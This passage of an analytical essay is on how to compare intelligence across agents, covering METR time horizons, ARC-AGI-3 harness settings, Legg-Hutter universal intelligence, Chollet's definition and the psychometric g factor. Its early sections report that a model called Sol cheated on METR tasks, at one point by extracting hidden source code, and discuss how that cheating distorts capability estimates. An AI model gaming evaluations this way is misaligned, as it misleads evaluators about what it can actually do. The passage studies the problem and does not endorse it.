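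The estimates vary so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can move the curve a long way. The Decoder also compares Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol's time horizon is either below Mythos Preview's or far above it, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Even under METR's usual rule, it is unclear which model ranks higher, because Sol's interval extends to 40 hours.

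In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to estimate, but evaluators still have to decide whether a cheating attempt should count as a success.

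### Whether any two performances are comparable

Barack and Jaegle raise the main objection to their own thesis. If intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, then any change of context seems to create a new possessor of intelligence. Notto with his notebook in the morning would be a different system from Notto with his notebook in the evening. The measure of success is also part of the context, so changing the measure would create another system. Judgements of intelligence would then be so specific that nobody could compare two performances.

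They answer with an analogy to fitting a line, *y* = *mx* + *b*, to data. The values of *x* and *y* vary along one line, but changing *m* or *b* gives a different line. Similarly, they say, some features of a context can vary while the agent-in-context stays the same, but changing others gives a different agent-in-context. They don't say which features are which, and they allow that changing any of them might give a different agent-in-context.

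Their answer shows that extended intelligence doesn't force us into over-specific judgements, but not how to avoid them. Anyone comparing performances has to decide what to hold constant, and their reason for comparing usually determines this. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features would learn more from the Provider Adapter score. Neither needs to consider the time of day the test took place.

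If a feature of the conditions is allowed to vary, someone has to decide how much each version of it counts, just as someone has to decide how much each target counts. At maximum effort, Astra averages 80.7% if the two harnesses count equally, but 66.3% if the Standard harness gets nine-tenths of the weight.

Holding a feature constant doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If we gave the same notebook to Notto and to a man who can't read, only Notto would benefit. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes this reasoning may reduce their performance more than that of models trained differently.

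Comparisons are safer when a change affects every agent in the same way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is how long new models' time horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor, the ratio between any two horizons stays the same.

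This doesn't help with Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness, so a change in how METR counts cheating affects Sol more than other models. ErnestScribbler also warns that the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, since that error would vary between models. And multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

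Barack and Jaegle call intelligence "incommensurable" across agents, but they reject only an overall ranking and still allow comparisons based on performance. They accept that evaluators can rank agents on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context. They also say that Otto would be more intelligent with the notebook than without it, because he would succeed more often.

Barack and Jaegle go too far when they conclude that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. Suppose engineers built a system that was better than the smartest human at every task people now do. Barack and Jaegle reply that such a system could exist only in a world with new technology and culture, where people would have different abilities because of their context. This is a good reason not to compare a future machine with people today. But evaluators could compare the machine with people of its own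 time, both when those people had its help and when they didn't, and it might still outperform them at every task.

### When a failure shows a poor test

Conditions can also hide what an agent can do. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons between humans and machines, arguing that a machine's failure may reflect a poor test rather than a missing capability.

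Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect the test conditions as well as Sol's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's trouble to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make OpenAI's explanation more credible.

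The Standard harness may still be a good test of a different capability, keeping good notes. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did much better than Sol under these conditions, and ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and used its own shorthand. A low score in the Standard harness may show that a model can't keep good notes, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't learn the rules of a new game. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the harness may not explain the whole shortfall.

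Success can mislead too. When Sol extracted the hidden source code, it didn't show that it could solve the task honestly, but it didn't show that it couldn't. If we treat METR's three figures as estimates of what Sol could do without cheating, each depends on a guess about the attempts in which it cheated:

- The figure of 11.3 hours assumes that Sol would have failed all of them.
- The figure of over 270 hours assumes that it would have succeeded every time.
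- The figure of 71 hours assumes that it would have done about as well as in its honest attempts at tasks of similar length.

The assumption behind 71 hours sounds the most reasonable, but it is too generous if Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck. To find out, METR could close the loopholes and run the tasks again. It could also reword the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

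### What belongs to the agent alone

If Sol could learn the games all along and the harness prevented it from showing this, then something about Sol stayed the same when OpenAI changed the settings. So it seems that the agent has a property independent of its conditions after all.

In one sense the ability does belong to the agent, and Barack and Jaegle's circuit analogy allows for this. A battery can't light a bulb by itself, but it has a disposition to produce a current. Similarly, Sol is disposed to play better when it keeps its reasoning, and it has this disposition even in a harness that deletes the reasoning. A pocket calculator would not improve with the same settings, so part of the explanation must lie in Sol.

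But this property is a pattern of results across conditions, not a single amount of ability. We can write it as a function *f*(*c*) that gives the agent's score on a target under conditions *c*. Evaluators can test claims about this pattern by predicting how the agent will do on unseen tasks or in new conditions. They can also check whether one agent dominates another across conditions, as they can across targets. Astra beats Sol in the Standard harness. It probably also beats Sol when both keep their reasoning, since Astra then scores at least 96.7% and Sol scored 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Sol and Mythos Preview have no such consistent order across the scoring rules in METR's estimates.

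An agent's score under the best possible conditions could serve as a single number for its competence, but only if there is a limit on the help it gets. Without a limit, the best conditions would include an answer sheet or, for Notto, a taxi. The limit has to allow help that reveals a capability and exclude help that replaces it, which is hard to do precisely. In a harness called PRO-LONG, for example, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers and planning tools for the games. ARC Prize says we should understand the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Still, a model that writes a maze solver has shown more ability than one that is given the solver.

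Theorists who want one scale for all agents need to separate the agent's contribution from everything else. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, tries to do this by defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given an agent's prior knowledge and experience. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants a definition that means the same thing for humans and AI agents. To set aside differences in their bodies, he assumes that AI agents can perceive and move as people do.

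Memory is harder to set aside. A person who plays a puzzle game remembers her reasoning from one move to the next, and we normally count this as part of her ability. A developer can turn the same kind of memory on or off for Sol with a setting. If we count it as part of Sol, the official harness tested an incomplete Sol. If we count it as a condition, a fair comparison would seem to require taking it away from the person too.

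## Definitions that would place every agent on one scale

Some AI researchers hope to define intelligence in a way that gives every possible agent a number, much as physicists did for temperature. People once had only their senses to judge which of two things was hotter, but now liquid helium and the surface of the Sun have places on the same scale. With a good enough definition of intelligence, researchers could ignore disagreements about how much chess or translation should count, much as physicists ignore disagreements about whether a room feels warm.

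Chen judges such definitions by standards he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, we should ask whether the new concept stays close to ordinary use and whether it is exact, fruitful and simple. In his view, it makes little sense to ask whether the new concept is right or wrong. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, for example, but zoologists found a concept that excludes whales more useful. So a definition of intelligence can rank some agents in surprising ways and still be good. But several definitions could meet Carnap's standards about equally well and rank agents differently.

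### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns its informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into an equation. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds each time with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so the model can represent almost any goal. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

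The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Universal intelligence is therefore a composite score, like the three agents' scores earlier, but it has infinitely many targets and its weights come from a formula.

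The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program. An environment with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 15-bit program has a weight of 1/32,768. Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the correct way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58, which would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity so that agents that prefer simple hypotheses score higher on average.

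Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor concerns which environment an agent is probably in, not how hard it is to do well there. Simple environments can be hard, and a hugely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy but has a tiny weight.

The equation ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learning program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. A version that remembers two steps back scores higher still, and so does one that also plans two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter don't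 know where humans would rank. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

This is the best case for defining intelligence on a single scale. The scale covers agents of every kind, and nobody has to decide how much weight chess should get. The weights also have a justification other than the ranking they produce, though not everyone accepts it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to success in decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, we would still know that the weights must be unequal, but we would have much less reason to favour simple environments.

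Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large random sample of environments. They also describe a related test that can be used in practice, the C-Test, in which José Hernández-Orallo asked people to continue or complete sequences of letters. He replaced K with a quantity that a computer can calculate, which also counts a program's running time. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (answer: m) has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (answer: d) has a complexity of 14. But the C-Test only tests prediction, while universal intelligence also covers acting.

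Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be good even if we can only approximate it, as with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. This seems right. Universal intelligence is less useful without an exact test, but there could still be a fact about how agents rank.

### Two specialists and two reference machines

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another, and program length varies between universal computers in the same way.

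Suppose a maze has a 3-bit program and a card game has a 10-bit program on one reference machine, and the lengths are swapped on another. One agent collects all the reward in the maze and none in the card game, and a second agent does the reverse. They do equally well in every other environment, so only the maze and the card game affect which agent ranks higher.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Maze specialist | Card specialist |
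|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program for maze | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Short program for card game | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 0.001 | 0.125 |

The maze specialist gets 128 times as much from these environments as the card specialist on one reference machine and 1/128 as much on the other, though neither agent has changed. Switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, unlike switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which never affects which of two objects is hotter.

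Computer scientists often treat the choice of machine as harmless because of the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first receives a translation program, so K can't differ between the two machines by more than the length of the translator. A difference of 7 bits doesn't matter when measuring the complexity of a billion-bit file. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so a 7-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 2⁷, or 128. A translator of 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of ordinary text, would allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

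Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines are simple. The example of the maze and the card game gives them some support. A third agent that collects 60 per cent of the reward in both tasks scores 0.076 from the two together on either machine, because it does equally well in both. It still ranks below whichever specialist the machine favours.

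Elsewhere, Legg and Hutter were strict about avoiding such free choices. They compared an agent that earns 0.9 per step from the start with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step. The explorer's total is lower until step 640 and higher after that, so which agent is better depends on how much we value early rewards. Legg and Hutter rejected an adjustable discount rate because they wanted a single definition of intelligence rather than a range. Instead, they had each environment determine how much early and late rewards count. They found no similar way to avoid choosing a reference machine.

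### How far the ranking can move

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how much the choice of machine could matter. They used a slightly different version of the measure and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible universal intelligence, but only if its weights are based on the same reference machine as the measure's.

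With a different reference machine, AIXI can score close to the bottom of the scale. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can describe an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the full reward forever after any other. We can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

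Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent's actions match those of a chosen agent, but permanently stops all reward after the first deviation. If this environment has enough weight, the best strategy is to copy the chosen agent, however foolish its behaviour. AIXI would copy it too, and would never find out whether deviating really ends all reward, because it would have to deviate to test this.

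Dominance can rank agents without weights only if somebody first limits the environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards it for acting as it does and punishes a rival for acting differently. B's dominance over C, for example, would disappear if all computable environments were included, because some of them reward C for the moves that B would not make.

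These theorems show what can happen under some choice of reference machine, and nobody would choose most of the machines used in the proofs. Choosing one would be like weighting tasks so that only long division counts, which would rank a calculator above a professor. Leike and Hutter themselves think we should regard these machines as unnatural. If theorists could say which machines are natural, and those machines mostly gave the same rankings, universal intelligence would still rank many pairs of agents.

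So far, nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose among machines. Markus Müller tried to identify the most basic machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

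Their figures also suggest that a limit on the length of translators might exclude machines that favour complicated agents and still admit some that favour very stupid ones. Ordinary programs need only about 7 extra bits to run on the machine that makes AIXI copy a favoured agent unless AIXI expects less than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured agent, so it is long if that agent is complicated, but it can be short if the agent does nothing.

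The weights in universal intelligence follow from one general principle, so they are not arbitrary in the way a list of favourite tasks would be. But the principle gives definite weights only after someone has chosen a machine, and that choice can change the ranking of agents that differ mainly in what they specialise in.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Critics have also argued that no agent could be intelligent in general, because every method does equally well across all problems. They rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

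The theorem concerns searching. Suppose there are finitely many places to look and finitely many values that each place might have. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a value to every place. A search method looks at one place at a time, never returns to a place, and can use the values it has found so far to choose where to look next. Let *d* be the list of values that it finds in its first *m* looks. Then for any two methods *a* and *b*, any *m* and any list *d*,

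Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*), summed over all functions *f*.

So if every function is equally likely, both methods have the same chance of finding any particular list of values. They therefore have the same average score on any measure that depends only on the values found.

For example, suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. Ann and Ben can each open two boxes, and both start with box 1. If Ann finds a prize there, she opens box 2 next, and otherwise she opens box 3. Ben does the opposite. If all eight possible arrangements of prizes are equally likely, Ann and Ben each find one prize on average. The contents of box 1 give them no information about the other boxes, so they gain nothing by using it to choose the next one.

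Now suppose boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, which leaves four equally likely arrangements. Ann finds 1.25 prizes on average and Ben finds 0.75. If boxes 1 and 2 always have different contents, their scores are reversed. These two sets of four make up all eight arrangements, so Ann's advantage in one set cancels Ben's in the other.

The theorem therefore depends on the equal probabilities. (Strictly, it is enough that moving the same contents to different boxes never makes an arrangement more or less likely.) Once some patterns are more common than others, one method can be better on average. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics make the universe a specialised environment. Micah Goldblum and co-authors have also replied that real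 problems are structured. Legg and Hutter don't weight environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to their measure.

Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless use the theorem against definitions that cover every computable task, and they list Legg and Hutter's as "not feasible". They add that an agent with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. But an agent doesn't have to spread its energy evenly to score well on universal intelligence, because a limited number of simple environments carry almost all the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also want a goal for AI research, and a goal should be achievable. But a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the end of it, just as the Kelvin scale is useful although nothing can be cooled to absolute zero.

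In the searches the theorem covers, all methods tie under equal weights, so any lead one method has comes from the weights. Ann is a better searcher than Ben only if arrangements in which the first two boxes match get more weight. A defender of a single scale therefore can't treat the weights as a small correction to a ranking that exists without them.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet objects to universal intelligence and to most AI benchmarks for a different reason. He argues that developers can raise an agent's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by providing unlimited training data. A high score may then reflect this preparation rather than the agent's ability to cope with anything new.

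Chollet's example is a program that stores situations together with good responses. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. The program can barely generalise, but with enough stored situations it could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Chollet also cites OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

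Chess skill is a better sign of other abilities in a person than in a machine, because a person has to learn the game, while Deep Blue's programmers did that work for it. In Chollet's view, a program that only encodes its programmer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof.

An agent could also get a high score for universal intelligence by storing answers. Leike and Hutter note that a program can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. Legg and Hutter don't see this as a problem. They say that if an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, it makes no difference whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of answers. They define intelligence as success, however an agent achieves it, whereas Chollet defines it as how well an agent turns what it starts with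 into new skill.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently an agent acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has encountered before. If two systems begin with similar knowledge, get similar practice and face tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. To apply this definition, he distinguishes the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a procedure that trains a neural network to play games is an intelligent system, and the trained network that plays one game is a skill program.

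A fair test of people and machines has to assume the same starting knowledge for both. Chollet proposes using what developmental psychologists think people are born with: a basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The tasks should not require language or anything else that people learn. They should be new to both the system and its developers, who could otherwise solve them and build in the answers.

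Legg and Hutter's measure also gives fast learners higher scores, because they collect more reward. But it doesn't subtract anything for knowledge the agent started with. Chollet's definition does, which makes it much better at distinguishing agents that learn well from agents that started out knowing a lot. However, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces entirely to it. We would probably call a physicist with forty years of experience more intelligent than Deep Blue even if she had become slow to learn new things.

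### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure learning, in their case by its speed, but for a somewhat different reason. They argue that a checklist of skills can never be complete because the number of possible skills is practically unlimited. Their proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do.

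They say their proposal is closest to Chollet's. But they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, because a system that practises against itself can surpass people without ever imitating them. They also think that emphasizing learning supplies a clear metric automatically.

Speed of learning is a less clear metric than its proponents suggest, because it depends on what we count. A person who played Dota 2 for ten hours a day for ten years would have played for about four years in total. OpenAI Five had more than ten thousand times as much practice. It was an extremely slow learner if we count practice, but much faster if we count calendar time, because developers can run many copies of a program at once. The ranking might change again if researchers counted electricity or computation.

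Learning speed alone also doesn't show whether a system was given the skill in advance. Suppose that one system has read every book about board games and another has read nothing, and the well-read system learns a new board game in half the time. Goldfeder and colleagues would rank it higher, since they measure how fast a system adapts and recommend giving AI systems generic knowledge so that they adapt faster. Chollet would first ask how much of its advantage came from the books. Goldfeder and colleagues' measure is more useful for choosing a system that must learn a job by a deadline, and Chollet's for finding out which learning method is better.

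### Choices that remain when the target is learning

Measuring learning removes one source of misleading scores, but someone still has to choose what the agents learn. Chollet says that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective", and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. He uses the range of human tasks because he thinks it is the only one we can study meaningfully at present. He also says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

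The choice of tasks matters even when the tasks look almost the same. Chollet reports that people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to go to the farthest point each time. People are also good at fitting flat shapes together, much less good with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions. A set of learning tasks that included many longest routes and four-dimensional puzzles would make humans look much less intelligent than the tasks Chollet prefers would.

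Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their measure to useful tasks, but they admit that they haven't defined usefulness or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible criteria, and describe the choice as largely separate from their argument. That may be true if the goal is to set a direction for research, but ranking two systems that learn different things quickly depends mainly on which tasks count as useful.

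Even if everyone agreed on the tasks and gave them equal weight, the ranking could depend on how we average the results. Suppose two learners start with the same knowledge, and we record how long each takes to become competent at a language and at a game.

| | Language | Game | Average time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner X | 100 hours | 40 hours | 70 hours | 0.018 skills per hour |
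| Learner Y | 400 hours | 10 hours | 205 hours | 0.051 skills per hour |

X is ahead on average time and Y is ahead on average speed, although both averages use the same four measurements. Each learner is four times as fast as the other at one of the tasks, so they tie on a third kind of average, based on ratios. The ranking also depends on the standard of competence, because one learner may reach a basic level first and another an expert level first.

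Chollet's definition also requires deciding what counts as prior knowledge. He wants to discount knowledge about the world, but not an agent's built-in strategies for learning, because he thinks those strategies are its intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is unclear. The brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could count as knowledge about space, which a fair test should discount, or as a way of learning about places, for which the agent should get credit. This is like the earlier question of whether Sol's memory belongs to Sol or to its test conditions.

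Developers can also raise a system's score on a test of learning by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, so that it learns new puzzles of that type quickly but nothing else. Chollet's requirement that the tasks be new to the developers helps, but someone has to judge how new they are, and he criticises tests that count unseen levels of a familiar video game as new. If practice can improve the skill of learning quickly, then a score for learning reflects performance on particular targets, as Barack and Jaegle said of averages over a collection of tests.

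A defender of a single scale could accept all of this and still hope that the choice of tasks, weighting and average makes little difference in practice. If X learned faster than Y at almost everything, X would come first under nearly any such choice. It is more plausible that one agent could lead at almost everything in learning than in skill, because skills depend so much on what each agent has practised. A definition can't establish that agents differ in this way, so researchers would have to measure how quickly the same agents learn many different things.

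## The evidence for general ability in people and other animals

For more than a century, psychologists have given the same people many different mental tests and compared the results. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. In a varied set of tests, every pair usually correlates positively, and psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one set is no guide to the other.)

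Many psychologists attribute the pattern to a general mental ability that people have to different degrees. They claim to have discovered this ability in the data, whereas Legg and Hutter, and also Chollet, had to choose what their scales would measure. If the psychologists are right, intelligence can be placed on a single scale, at least in people.

### Extracting a general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. At a preparatory school, he compared pupils' standing in four subjects with their musical ability and with how well they could tell apart two nearly identical notes on a single-stringed instrument. "English" in the table covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography.

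| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | | | | | 0.958 |
| French | 0.83 | | | | | 0.882 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | 0.803 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | 0.750 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.673 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.646 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. To extract a general factor from them, we suppose that each score has two parts, one due to a factor that all the tests share and one peculiar to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between two of them equals the product of their loadings:

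r(a, b) = L(a) × L(b).

This lets us work backwards from the correlations. For any three tests a, b and c,

L(a)² = r(a, b) × r(a, c) / r(b, c),

because the loadings of b and c cancel out. If we use French and music, the squared loading of classics is 0.83 × 0.63 / 0.57 = 0.917, so the loading is 0.958. If we use English and maths instead, it is 0.92. Real data never fit perfectly, so researchers look for the loadings that come closest to all the correlations at once. The loadings in the table, from doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics*, reproduce every correlation to within 0.06. For example, they imply that English and pitch should correlate at 0.803 × 0.673 = 0.54, which is the figure Spearman found.

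The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here that share ranges from 92 per cent for classics to 42 per cent for music, with an average of 63 per cent. Psychologists call this factor the general factor, or *g*. It summarises how people's scores vary together but doesn't explain why they do.

Spearman also tested the hearing, sight and sense of weight of the 24 oldest children at a village school. The results correlated with ratings of the children's intelligence at only 0.38 on average. Because errors of measurement lower correlations, he divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 was the average correlation among the ratings and 0.25 the average among the sensory measures. This gave about 1, from which he concluded that intelligence and sensory discrimination had exactly the same common element. To check the formula, he had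 a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. The formula, applied to the bands they hit, correctly indicated that they had been aiming at the same series of bands.

The formula is sound, but with only 24 children the result is fragile. If the correlation between the senses had been 0.35 instead of 0.25, the result would have been 0.87. Spearman stated his general law more cautiously than his conclusion about the senses. He attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and his later critics argued for a group of functions.

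### The same factor from different tests

The general factor usually accounts for less of the difference in people's performance than it did at Spearman's school. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) describe John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies, including some by researchers who had claimed not to find a general factor. In every study, the scores correlated positively and a general factor accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in performance, sometimes more.

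The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) covers 52,340 people in 97 samples. A single factor emerged directly from 71 samples, and another 23 had several factors that shared one common factor. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variation.

Deary and colleagues reject Stephen Jay Gould's argument in *The Mismeasure of Man* that the statistical method makes a general factor inevitable. The method will always find a largest factor, but it can't make the correlations positive. If people became good at languages at the expense of mathematics, Spearman's table would have contained negative numbers.

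A more serious worry is that each set of tests might have its own general factor. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) examined this in *Just one g*. Their 436 adult participants, mostly twins who had grown up apart and the twins' relatives and spouses, took 42 tests from three batteries. Different psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about how mental abilities are structured. The general factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

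*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five test batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Correlations involving the factor from one battery, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, were as low as 0.77, while the factors from the other four correlated with each other at 0.95 or more. The Cattell test has only four tasks, all pattern puzzles, and measures based on very few tasks agree less well, as in the earlier example of Model X and Model Y.

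For people, these results largely answer the objection that any overall ranking is arbitrary. They slightly overstate the agreement seen in practice, because the correlations are between estimated factors, from which the method has removed measurement error and anything specific to each test. According to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, human ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. At 0.45, people's average scores on two different sets of fourteen tests would correlate at about 0.92. The two averages would rank a random pair of people in opposite orders about 13 per cent of the time, mostly when the two people had similar scores.

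The batteries also have much in common, since their designers all tried to cover what psychologists regard as mental abilities. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they thought it not directly relevant to cognitive ability, and omitted tests of originality and drawing to save time. Their results show that the choice of cognitive tests matters little, but not that the same factor would appear if we included everything that people do well or badly.

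### What the factor predicts

Overall scores on intelligence tests help predict later outcomes. Deary and colleagues report that scores at about age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national examination results at 16. Scores at 11 also correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. Test scores are moderately good predictors of how well people learn and do their jobs. An advantage of 15 IQ points in youth goes with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of death and of various illnesses over the following decades.

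These associations differ in strength. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in examination results. The correlation between childhood scores and mortality is about 0.15 to 0.2, so it accounts for 4 per cent of the variation at most. A small effect on mortality can matter across a whole population but is of little use in predicting how long one person will live.

Much of the predictive power of cognitive tests seems to come from the general factor. According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, tests that load highly on this factor generally predict success at school and at work better than tests with low loadings, though the paper argues that more specific abilities also have some predictive value. Kaufman (2012) extracted one general factor from children's cognitive tests and another from their school achievement tests, and found that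 the two correlated at 0.83 on average.

In people, an overall score helps predict performance on tasks that were not part of the test, but it leaves a lot out. If the general factor accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in scores on a typical test, the other 60 per cent comes from narrower abilities, skills specific to that test, and error.

### Correlations without a general ability

A good predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast two ways of understanding a factor. Repeated readings from several poor thermometers would correlate, and a factor analysis would recover temperature, which causes them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it doesn't cause any of them. Psychologists disagree about whether *g* is like temperature or like the index.

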